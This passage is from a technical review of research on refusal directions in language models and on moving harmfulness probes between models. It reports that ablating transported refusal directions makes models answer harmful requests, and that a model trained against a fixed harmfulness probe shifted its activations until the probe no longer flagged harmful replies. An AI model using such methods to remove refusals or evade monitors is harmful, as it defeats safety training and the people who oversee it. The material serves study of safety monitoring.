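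The changes come early in training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation at the last marker had halved after 25 of 200 training steps, while compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) similarly found that the refusal direction drifted throughout instruction fine-tuning in three models, with the largest shift near the start.

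*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fragility score to predict, before training, which models will lose their refusals. The score is based on how a model separates harmful from harmless prompts at each layer. Among the initially safe models fine-tuned on 200 harmless examples, the one with the lowest score complied least with harmful requests afterwards. This is weak evidence that the score predicts fragility in general, and the score also tends to rise with the number of layers, whether or not deeper models are more fragile.

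Unlike the training described above, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) targeted the probe itself, rewarding a model for replies that a harmfulness probe scored as safe. When the probe stayed fixed, the model's activations shifted until the probe no longer flagged harmful replies. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, and a newly fitted probe could still detect harm.

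## Do independently trained models share the same direction?

Independently trained models do not share coordinates, so researchers need an alignment map between their activation spaces to tell whether two models represent refusal in the same way.

### The Procrustes rotation

Run the same texts through a source model and a target model, subtract each model's mean activation, and put the results in the columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$, so that matching columns come from the same text. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix that brings the source's activations as close as possible to the target's:

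$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t\rVert_F^2 .$$

An orthogonal matrix does not change lengths, so the only part of this expression that depends on $R$ is $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R X_s X_t^\top)$. Take the singular value decomposition $X_t X_s^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. The trace then equals

$$\mathrm{tr}(R X_s X_t^\top) = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(U^\top R V)_{ii}.$$

No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $U^\top R V$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^\top$.

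The two-dimensional models A and B from the start of the report, where B is A turned by 90 degrees, give

$$X_B X_A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4\\ 36 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps A's direction $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which is B's own direction. The singular values are 36 and 4, so the coordinate along which the prompts vary most has nine times as much weight in the fit. If the two models have different widths, the same formula gives a matrix that preserves lengths and angles only within a subspace.

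Earlier work used more flexible maps. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used a learned map to carry refusal between two sizes of model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, object that a flexible map can construct the target's own refusal direction, so a successful transfer does not show that the source had it too. Ridge regression, for example, gives

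$$W = X_t X_s^\top (X_s X_s^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Every output of the ridge map $W$ is a combination of the target's activations on the fitting texts. If many of those texts are harmful and many are harmless, many outputs have a large component along the target's harmfulness direction, almost regardless of the input. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, random source directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping. A rotation, by contrast, preserves angles, so if a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the source's refusal direction, the two stay nearly perpendicular after the rotation.

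### Training the same model again from a new seed

The simplest test compares models that differ only by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three one-billion-parameter base models trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave four copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve chat models.

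For each chat model, they computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. As a causal test, they ablated a direction and measured $p$, the share of replies to plain harmful requests that were not refusals. They compared the effect of a direction from another model with that of the target's own:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

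A value of 1 means the other model's direction worked as well as the target's own, and 0 means it had no effect. Ablating the target's own direction raised $p$ from 26 to 94 percent on average.

| Direction ablated | Mean effect $T$ | Range over 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, other safety-training seed, unrotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| Other pretraining run, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
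| Other pretraining run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| Other pretraining run, map fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues decided to count a rotated direction as successful if its effect was at least 0.5 and exceeded the mismatched map's by at least 0.3. The rotated directions met both conditions in 11 of the 12 targets. A second rotation, which they fitted after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, also succeeded in 11 targets but failed in a different one. In the target where the first rotation failed, with an effect of 0.427, the second had an effect of 1.05, so the first rotation's failure seems to come from the fit rather than from the lack of a shared direction.

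The first two rows of the table show that the coordinates of a refusal direction depend heavily on the pretraining run. At a layer and token that Chang and colleagues fixed in advance, refusal directions from the same run had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, while those from different runs averaged −0.02. Even when two runs share the same data, architecture and safety training, a vector from one has to be rotated into the other's coordinates before it is useful there.

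A direction that works after rotation is not necessarily the target model's own refusal direction. In three targets, the rotated directions had effects of 0.90 to 1.20, although their best cosine with any candidate refusal direction in the target was only about 0.5. If an activation lay entirely along the target's own direction, ablating a vector at a cosine of 0.5 would remove a quarter of it. Either that modest reduction is enough to stop these models refusing, or refusal has several dimensions and the rotated vector removes a different part of it. In three other targets, directions with cosines above 0.9 had effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transport the direction between models, but they do not conclude that the result is the target's own direction.

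### Carrying a direction to another architecture

Transformers move information between tokens by attention. Other architectures do it differently, so they are a harder test of whether models share a direction. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running state $s_t$ and updates it at each token $x_t$:

$$s_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\,s_{t-1} + (\Delta_t B_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t.$$

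Bosco and Srinivasan transferred directions from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and from Mistral-7B to Falcon-Mamba. Falcon-Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, and each layer adds an output based on $y_t$ to the residual stream. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model with a different update rule, and Zamba2 is a hybrid that combines state-space layers with attention.

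They first used a rotation to transfer harmfulness probes from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba. One test used harmful and harmless prompts with the same sentence templates and similar lengths. A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts, while Falcon-Mamba's own probe and the rotated transformer probe both reached 1.00. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the transformer probe's AUROC was 0.33.

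Perfect scores can hide differences between probes, so Bosco and Srinivasan also held out one category of XSTest at a time and fitted the probes and the rotation on the other seven. The rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95. In the hardest category, discrimination, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. The two probes' scores correlated at 0.99 across categories.

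They argue that if the map had merely found the target's own harmfulness direction, its results would not track which categories are hard for the target. This argument seems mistaken. Difficulty depends on where the target places its prompts, so a copy of the target's direction would do badly on the same categories as the target's own probe. The close tracking shows that the rotated direction is similar to the target's, but not how the rotation found it.

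The causal test asks whether the transported refusal direction affects behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan removed it while the target answered harmful requests, and a language model judged whether the replies were unsafe. As a control, they sent a random source direction through the same map and made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction:

| Target and place of intervention | Source | Unsafe replies, no change | Transported direction removed | Random direction removed |
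|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5 percent, so the transported directions worked about as well. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because almost any change at that point in the network disturbs refusal, and even a random direction made nearly a third of the replies unsafe. The transport seems to have worked, since the rotated direction had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with RWKV-6's own. The effect at Zamba2's attention output is too small to be decisive.

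All of these rotations go from a transformer to another architecture. In reverse, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, removing the rotated direction appeared to make 92.5 percent of replies unsafe, but only 3 percent of them were coherent, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not count this as evidence. The ridge map worked both ways for three pairs of models. For instance, removing Falcon-Mamba's mapped direction from Llama raised unsafe replies from 2.5 to 79 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for Llama's own direction and 8 percent for a random one. One objection to these results is that a flexible map can construct the direction it is supposed to transport.

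Researchers can also test transfer by adding a direction. When Bosco and Srinivasan added Llama's ridge-mapped refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba, the success rate of prefix injection, an attack that dictates how the reply should begin, fell from 97 to 28.5 percent. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) rebuilt one model's refusal direction in another from a shared set of 20 concept directions, without using a rotation. It reports that removing the rebuilt direction consistently reduced refusals across eight pairs of models.

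### Scaling, and where to read the direction

The rotation into Falcon-Mamba worked only after Bosco and Srinivasan standardised the activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. With raw activations, the direction transported from Llama had a cosine of 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and the one from Mistral had a cosine of 0.35. Removing either barely changed behaviour. After standardising, the cosine was about 0.998. The refusal direction may lie mostly in coordinates with a small spread, while the fit gives most weight to those with a large spread, as the singular values of 36 and 4 in the small example illustrate. Chang and colleagues succeeded with raw activations in most of their models, probably because models with the same architecture and data have activations of similar scale.

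Standardising also makes the test less strict. If $D_s$ and $D_t$ are diagonal matrices of standard deviations, the whole map from one model's centred activations to the other's is

$$h \mapsto D_t\,R\,D_s^{-1}h,$$

which stretches the space as well as rotating it. The stretches come from each model's own spread and not from an attempt to match the two models, so they are a much smaller concession than ridge regression. But the map no longer preserves angles exactly.

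The place where researchers read the direction matters too. Bosco and Srinivasan distinguish a layer's fresh output from the residual stream to which the layer adds it. They compared the two while keeping the size of the intervention constant within each model. The table shows the success rate of prefix injection, which was 98 percent in both models without any intervention:

| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
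|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended a lot on where the direction was estimated and little on where it was added. The 100 percent figure mostly reflects broken text that the judge counted as compliance.

The refusal direction also seems to exist in the residual stream, so their conclusion that it must be read at the fresh output seems too strong. Steering much more weakly along a direction from Llama's residual stream cut attack success from 27.5 to 7.5 percent and left the text coherent. Arditi and colleagues and Chang and colleagues also found residual-stream directions whose ablation largely stopped refusals, and the direction that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred to RWKV-6 came from Llama's residual stream. The fresh output does have a useful advantage,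 since it seems to tolerate a wider range of steering strengths.

In RWKV-6, the effect of adding the refusal direction depended on the site. Adding it to the residual stream at four times the activation's length left attack success at 47.5 percent. Adding it to one of the fresh outputs at a quarter of the activation's length there lowered attack success to 17.5 percent, while a random vector of the same length raised it to 82.5 percent. A transfer between two models can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong site, even if the models share a direction.

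### Harmful texts can supply the match

A rotation can turn any one direction onto any other, although it cannot stretch the space. If the texts used to fit the rotation include harmful and harmless prompts, those prompts can determine which direction in one model is mapped onto which direction in the other, even if the models have little else in common.

Suppose half the texts are harmful, with $y_i = 1$, and half are harmless, with $y_i = -1$. The source's activation on text $i$ is $y_i a + e_i$ and the target's is $y_i b + f_i$, where $e_i$ and $f_i$ are unrelated to the label and to each other. With $N$ texts and $N$ large,

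$$\frac{1}{N}X_t X_s^\top \approx b\,a^\top .$$

This matrix has one nonzero singular value, which pairs the direction of $a$ with that of $b$. The Procrustes rotation therefore carries the source's harmfulness direction exactly onto the target's, even though the two models have nothing in common except which texts they separate as harmful. Randomly mismatching the prompts removes the term $b\,a^\top$, so the transfer fails in the control, as it does in the published experiments. A more informative control would mismatch prompts only within each class. If the transfer still worked, the labels alone would be enough to explain it.

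Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotations on harmful and harmless prompts, as did Chang and colleagues, so this concern applies to both. It could explain why the transported directions in the cross-architecture tests had cosines of 0.998 and 1.00 with the target model's own directions, higher than the 0.96 that Joad and colleagues got by resampling prompts within one model.

A diagnostic by Chang and colleagues also suggests that the match depends partly on which tokens are used to fit the rotation. They fitted it on 12,691 pairs of activations, one for each token after the first, and about half of these tokens belonged to the chat template, which is the same in every prompt. With the template tokens included, the rotated directions had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with the refusal directions of the four models from one of the pretraining runs. Without them, the cosines fell to between 0.12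 and 0.30. The refusal directions come from template tokens, so a rotation that matches two models on ordinary words need not match them on those tokens. If one model's activation space were simply a rotated copy of the other's, a rotation fitted on ordinary words should have matched the refusal directions too.

Another result suggests the same for models with different architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan computed a persona direction, the change that a role-play jailbreak makes to a harmful prompt's activation. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.65 (an angle of about 49 degrees) in Llama's residual stream but −0.49 (about 119 degrees) at the point in RWKV-6 where they intervened. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can map both of Llama's directions onto their counterparts. Standardising loosens this constraint, but the difference between the angles is large. The refusal direction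 may carry over to RWKV-6 without keeping its relation to other concepts.

Fitting the rotation on neutral text avoids the problem of labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) fitted it on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The paper reports the cosine between each rotated difference-in-means direction and the target model's own, corrected for estimation noise and for the limited part of the space that 600 sentences cover. A value of 1 would mean the models share the direction completely. Among four Qwen and Gemma models, the corrected cosine was 0.63 on one dataset of harmful and harmless requests and 0.51 on another. For 18 other pairs that included a Llama or an OLMo model, it was 0.46 and 0.30, respectively. These values are far above chance, so the models share part of the direction, but a large part seems to be specific to each model. The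 rotated probes still separated harmful from harmless requests well, which does not require the directions to agree closely.

### Comparisons that need no map

Some comparisons avoid fitting a map altogether. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models arrange the same prompts in a similar pattern:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_t X_s^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s X_s^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert X_t X_t^\top\rVert_F}.$$

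Rotating either space leaves this number unchanged. In the SKIN-DEEP study, Lee and colleagues computed it for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Every pair of models scored higher than it did in any run with shuffled prompts. But half the prompts were harmful, so a high score could again come mostly from the labels.

The same study found that the separation between classes peaked at different relative depths in different models, so comparing layers with the same number or relative depth could miss a direction that two models share. Removing the direction of greatest variance reduced refusals most clearly in Llama, while removing the difference-in-means direction did so in Qwen and SOLAR. Each intervention covered a single layer, so a direction that failed there might still work at another layer.

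Scores along each model's own direction are also unaffected by rotation, and they allow a more specific comparison. Chang and colleagues scored 3,212 jailbreak prompts along each model's refusal direction and correlated the scores between models, correcting for noise. Models from the same pretraining run had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Models from different runs had correlations of 0.42 to 0.67 at the layer chosen in advance, and somewhat higher ones at a later layer. All the prompts are harmful, so these correlations cannot come from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The scores from different runs therefore reflect some of the same differences between jailbreaks, but the directions are far from interchangeable.

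Harmfulness directions seemed to agree much better than refusal directions, but mostly because the scores depended on the last token of the instruction. Scores measured at that token had correlations of about 0.99 between runs in 21 of the 25 sets of training data that Chang and colleagues studied. In nearly every run, the token's identity explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance in the scores. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84 percent of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones, so the direction may largely have marked how a prompt ended. When the researchers compared only prompts with the same last token, the correlation in those 21 sets fell to 0.74, about the same as for refusal.

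### Writing whole activations into another model

If two models' activations differed only by a rotation, one model should be able to continue from the other's activation after it is rotated. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated states and weights back into a running model. The attempts did not meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance, and the rest of their study only reads activations.

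This is a much harder test than removing one direction. On neutral sentences that they had not used for fitting, their rotated activations had a median cosine of about 0.60 with the target's real ones, measured from the mean. For two vectors of equal length $r$, the error is then

$$\sqrt{2 - 2(0.60)}\;r \approx 0.89\,r,$$

which is nearly as long as the vector itself. Replacing the target's state with such an approximation would disturb almost everything that later layers compute. Ablation leaves the rest of the activation alone and needs only one direction to be roughly right. The failed attempts are therefore evidence against treating the two spaces as interchangeable, but they don't contradict the finding that a rotated refusal direction can control refusal in another model.

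## Can a detector trained on one model be used on another?

A rotated harmfulness probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in a new model even if it isn't closely aligned with that model's own harmfulness direction. Rotating the probe could save work for an operator who has to replace the model behind a monitor. Tsatsos found that the old probe can often be reused unchanged if the new model is a further-trained version of the old one. But if the new model comes from a different pretraining run, the operator normally has to train a new probe on labelled examples, which may no longer exist or may belong to a company that can't share them.

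Two papers from late 2026 test whether unlabelled texts can replace the labels. Both methods only read activations, which requires a much looser match between models than writing activations into a model.

Copying a probe's weights to another model does not work, even between models with the same number of layers and the same activation width. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes for unsafe replies between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. The average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* compares probes for four model families. Each probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 on its own model, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.02 in absolute value.

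### Rotating the probe

Alpman and Altun tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Run 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD through the old and the new model. Record the last token's activation 60 percent of the way through each network.
2. Fit the Procrustes rotation $R$ that carries the old model's centred activations onto the new model's.
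3. Compute a probe $w$ on the old model from labelled prompts.
4. Score each prompt in the new model with $(Rw)^\top h$.

The method runs no labelled prompts through the new model, and scoring takes a single dot product. The main limit is the number of sentences. After centring, 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, while the models have 2,560 to 4,096, so the map discards any part of $w$ outside that span. In the four main tasks, this capped the cosine between the rotated probe and the new model's own probe at roughly 0.70 to 0.90.

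### Describing a text by its distances to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by how far it lies from a fixed set of anchor texts $a_1, \dots, a_k$. The idea comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. Bakker and Louizos apply it in four steps:

1. For each text $x$, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector $g(x)$. This avoids having to decide which layers of two models correspond.
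2. Compute the angle between the text and each anchor,

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,k .$$

3. Train a logistic regression on these $k$ angles, using the old model and labelled texts.
4. Run the same anchors through the new model, compute the same $k$ angles for each new text there, and apply the regression unchanged.

The number of angles is the same in every model, whatever its width or depth, and rotating a model's activations doesn't change the angles. In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, the first harmful prompt is at $(3,1)$ in model A and $(-1,3)$ in model B. An anchor at $(1,0)$ in A would be at $(0,1)$ in B. The angle between prompt and anchor is 18.4 degrees in both models, although the coordinates differ.

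The method needs different models to arrange the anchors in similar ways. To test this, Bakker and Louizos shuffled 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7 percent correctly, compared with 0.16 percent for random matching. The share was 21 to 47 percent for models in the same family but only 5 to 10 percent for models from different families. This suggests that much of the detail in the arrangement is specific to a family.

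### How much performance survives

Both papers compare a transferred probe with a native one, which is a probe of the same kind trained with labels on the new model. Retention is the share of the native probe's advantage over guessing that the transferred probe keeps:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}.$$

On XSTest, Alpman and Altun's rotated difference-in-means probes had an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.976 for native ones. Retention is therefore $0.470/0.476$, or about 99 percent. The table gives medians for the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma models:

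| Task | Transferred difference in means | Native difference in means | Retention | Transferred logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless prompt (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 0.705 |

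The XSTest result is more impressive than the result on hh-rlhf, a set of prompts that Anthropic collected. The probes tested on XSTest were trained on a different set of requests, JailbreakBench, so both the model and the dataset changed. In the 18 pairs that include a Llama or OLMo model, retention was 96.5 percent on XSTest and 99.0 percent on hh-rlhf.

Retention can make a transfer look better than it is, because a high AUROC changes little when class separation falls. If scores are normally distributed, the XSTest figures imply that the rotated probe keeps about 95 percent of the native separation $d'$, not 99 percent. Retention also depends on which native probe is used for comparison. On TruthfulQA, the rotated probe keeps 86 percent of the advantage of a native difference-in-means probe, but only 74 percent of the advantage of a native logistic probe, which is the better detector.

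Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a larger gap between retention measured by AUROC and by $d'$. They transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using ridge maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. Each map $M$ predicts the original model's activations from the new model's, so a probe $w$ becomes $M^\top w$ on the new model. Retention was 81 to 91 percent by AUROC but only 65 to 79 percent by $d'$.

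### Detecting unsafe replies

Bakker and Louizos tested a harder safety task. Six models answered prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 labelled each exchange as safe or unsafe, and the probes had to predict that label from activations during the reply. The label covers unsafe content in general, not just abusive language as the name Toxic-chat might suggest.

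| Dataset | Native probe on angles | Average transferred probe | Retention | Selected transferred probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% | 0.836 | 90% |

They chose a probe for a new model by testing each candidate on the other models they had labels for and keeping the one that did best. This requires labels from several source models but none from the new one.

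The losses are larger when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 10 percent. The native probes then caught 82 percent of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 66 percent on Toxic-chat, while the selected transferred probes caught 64 and 53 percent. Results also varied a lot between model pairs. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.829, but one moved the other way had 0.429, which is worse than guessing.

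The selected probe gave mixed results on three models outside the original six. On Toxic-chat, it scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, close to the native probe's 0.896, but on Gemma-3-12B it scored 0.726, compared with the native probe's 0.869. The BeaverTails scores were lower, from 0.575 to 0.792, but they are very uncertain because, on average, only 1 to 5 percent of these models' replies were unsafe. One of OLMo-3's test sets contained no unsafe replies at all.

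Changing the dataset can lower a probe's score more than changing the model. On Toxic-chat, probes trained on that dataset scored 0.875, while probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.702 on the same model. Changing the model as well lowered the score only to 0.651, with a selected probe.

### Which method works better?

Alpman and Altun ran Bakker and Louizos's method on their own four tasks and found it weaker than rotation. Its median AUROC was 0.712 with logistic probes, compared with 0.820 for rotation, and 0.706 with difference-in-means probes, compared with 0.878. A faulty implementation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because native probes on the angles scored between 0.75 and 0.98. Part of the gap comes from layers whose activations differ in size between models. Scaling every layer's activations to the same length raised the logistic result to 0.735.

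The comparison may still put the anchor method at a disadvantage. Alpman and Altun used 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos took anchors from each task's training data. If the anchors are all encyclopedia prose, a harmful and a harmless request may have very similar angles to all of them. Alpman and Altun's rotation also improved, from 0.878 to 0.902, when they fitted it on unlabelled texts from the task's domain. The comparison is good evidence for rotation when only neutral text is available, but it doesn't show which method is better with anchors from the task.

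Using training data as anchors also makes the method less useful in practice. If the labels depend only on the text, an operator who still has the labelled training texts can run them through the new model and train a probe on that model directly. The anchor method saves more work when each label depends on the new model's reply, as in the tests with Llama Guard.

### Why the simpler probe transfers better

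In Alpman and Altun's four main tasks, difference-in-means probes transferred as well as logistic ones or better. To find out why, they compared a family of probes,

$$w(\gamma) = \big[(1-\gamma)\Sigma + \gamma s I\big]^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within a class and $s$ is the average variance per coordinate. At $\gamma = 1$, this is the difference in means. Smaller values give more weight to directions along which activations vary little within a class, as logistic regression also tends to do. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1 raised the AUROC of transferred probes from 0.866 to 0.970 on XSTest and from 0.602 to 0.824 on TruthfulQA.

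A probe that relies on low-variance directions can be better on its own model and worse elsewhere. Suppose the class means differ by $(4,1)$, and the variances within each class are 16 and 0.25. The difference-in-means probe is $(4,1)$, while full covariance adjustment gives $(0.25,4)$. Now suppose the second coordinate has no counterpart in the new model, so the map replaces it with noise of the same variance:

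| Probe | AUROC on the old model | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, $(4,1)$ | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Covariance-adjusted, $(0.25,4)$ | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Alpman and Altun's measurements fit this account. In every pair and task, high-variance directions matched better between models than low-variance ones. Low-variance directions were also hard to estimate. With $\gamma = 0.3$, probes from two halves of the same training data had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference in means. The common practice of choosing a logistic probe's regularisation by how well it works on the old model makes the problem worse, because it favours probes that rely on these directions.

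But this is only part of the explanation. Alpman and Altun predicted that the advantage of the difference in means would shrink with more training data, but it did not shrink reliably in any task, and on XSTest it grew from 0.034 to 0.064. Part of the XSTest gap comes from the change of dataset, since logistic probes trained on more JailbreakBench prompts also did worse on XSTest when they were trained and tested on the same model. The difference in means also had no advantage on prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, where transferred logistic probes scored 0.835 and difference-in-means probes 0.781.

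Sadeghi and Becker's results also cast doubt on whether the rule is general. Within each of their models, the best covariance-adjusted probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. With 81 percent retention, an adjusted probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.87, higher than many native difference-in-means probes. But their best probes correspond to about $\gamma = 0.5$, where Alpman and Altun's figures for TruthfulQA imply retention of only 56 percent. The studies used different models, layers, prompt formats and maps, and Sadeghi and Becker had over 20 times as many neutral texts. More texts help adjusted probes, as raising the number from 600 to 20,000 increased the average AUROC of Alpman and Altun's rotated logistic probes from 0.820 to 0.863.

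### Why a closer fit can make transfer worse

A rotation is a rigid map, so more flexible maps can predict the activations of unseen neutral sentences better. Alpman and Altun found that every flexible map they tried did so, and that every one gave worse transfer:

| Map fitted on 600 sentences | Cosine between predicted and real activations | AUROC of transferred probes, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
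| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Rotation plus a neural correction | 0.66 | 0.853 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 |

Even with 20,000 sentences, ridge regression fitted better than the rotation but transferred worse (AUROC 0.870 versus 0.891), so a shortage of sentences doesn't explain why it transferred worse.

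Alpman and Altun attribute the result to shrinkage. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the part of its prediction that comes from an input direction with singular value $\sigma$ by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}.$$

The factor is close to 1 for directions along which the neutral sentences vary a lot, and close to 0 for those along which they vary little. In the fits, it averaged 0.88 in the quarter of directions with the most variance and 0.12 in the quarter with the least. This barely affects how well the map predicts neutral sentences, because 97 percent of their variance is in the top quarter. But the other three quarters contain 20 percent of the squared length of a native TruthfulQA probe and 40 percent for a MATH-500 probe, so a map can predict encyclopedia sentences well while removing much of what a probe uses.

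Logistic probes give low-variance directions too much weight, while ridge maps nearly delete them. A rotated difference in means weights each direction in proportion to the gap between the classes along it.

The shrinkage is clear, but the evidence that it causes the worse transfer is less direct. Alpman and Altun point out that with 20,000 sentences, rotated probes had an average cosine of 0.43 with native ones, while the flexible maps gave 0.07 to 0.14. But their own MATH-500 results show that low cosines don't necessarily mean poor transfer. They also report a lower signal-to-noise ratio for the flexible maps, but this ratio is the class separation $d'$, so the lower value is mostly another sign that the probes work less well.

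### Good transfer with a low cosine

On MATH-500, the rotated and native probes were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.13, or about 83 degrees), yet retention was about 95 percent. Retention can be high at such an angle because a probe's score depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them, and a direction with a small gap can also have a small spread.

A transferred probe can perform about as well as a native one even when the cosine similarity between them is low. Suppose the class means in the new model differ by $(8,1)$, and the standard deviations within each class are 8 and 1 along the two axes. The native difference-in-means probe is $(8,1)$, and its cosine similarity with a transferred probe along $(0,1)$ is $1/\sqrt{65}$, or about 0.12. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the class means are $65/\sqrt{64^2+1}$, or about 1.02, apart along the native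 probe and 1 apart along the transferred probe. Both probes have an AUROC of about 0.76.

A probe that transfers well is therefore weak evidence that two models share a direction, because many directions in the new model may separate the classes, and the transfer shows only that the map produced one of them.

### Choosing the texts and the source models

Making the sentences more varied can help more than adding more of them. Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with 600 texts divided between prose, code, dialogue and ten languages other than English. On prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of difference-in-means probes rose from 0.781 to 0.887, higher than with 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Results on the four main tasks barely changed. The earlier *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) also found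 that transfer depends on the domain. When the researchers moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, the probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but needed retraining for code and language.

If an operator has unlabelled prompts from the right domain, a simpler option is to score them with the old probe on the old model, then fit a new probe to predict those scores from the new model's activations. In Alpman and Altun's tests, this did as well as rotation with in-domain prompts (0.903 and 0.902) but worse than rotation with SQuAD sentences.

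Combining several source models also helps. Averaging rotated probes from different families closed 38 to 46 percent of the gap between transferred and native probes on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500. The gain on XSTest was only 0.006 because the gap was already small. Kim and Han (2026, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*) use anchors to define shared coordinates for behavioural directions. They report that two source models and a fixed set of anchors are enough to approximate a direction that transfers to unseen models.

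Moving a probe through a series of models is riskier than transferring it directly. Alpman and Altun rotated probes from one model to a second and then to a third, using different sentences for each step. On JailbreakBench, the median probe kept 97 percent of the advantage that direct transfer gave, but the worst kept only 47 percent.

### When the label depends on the model

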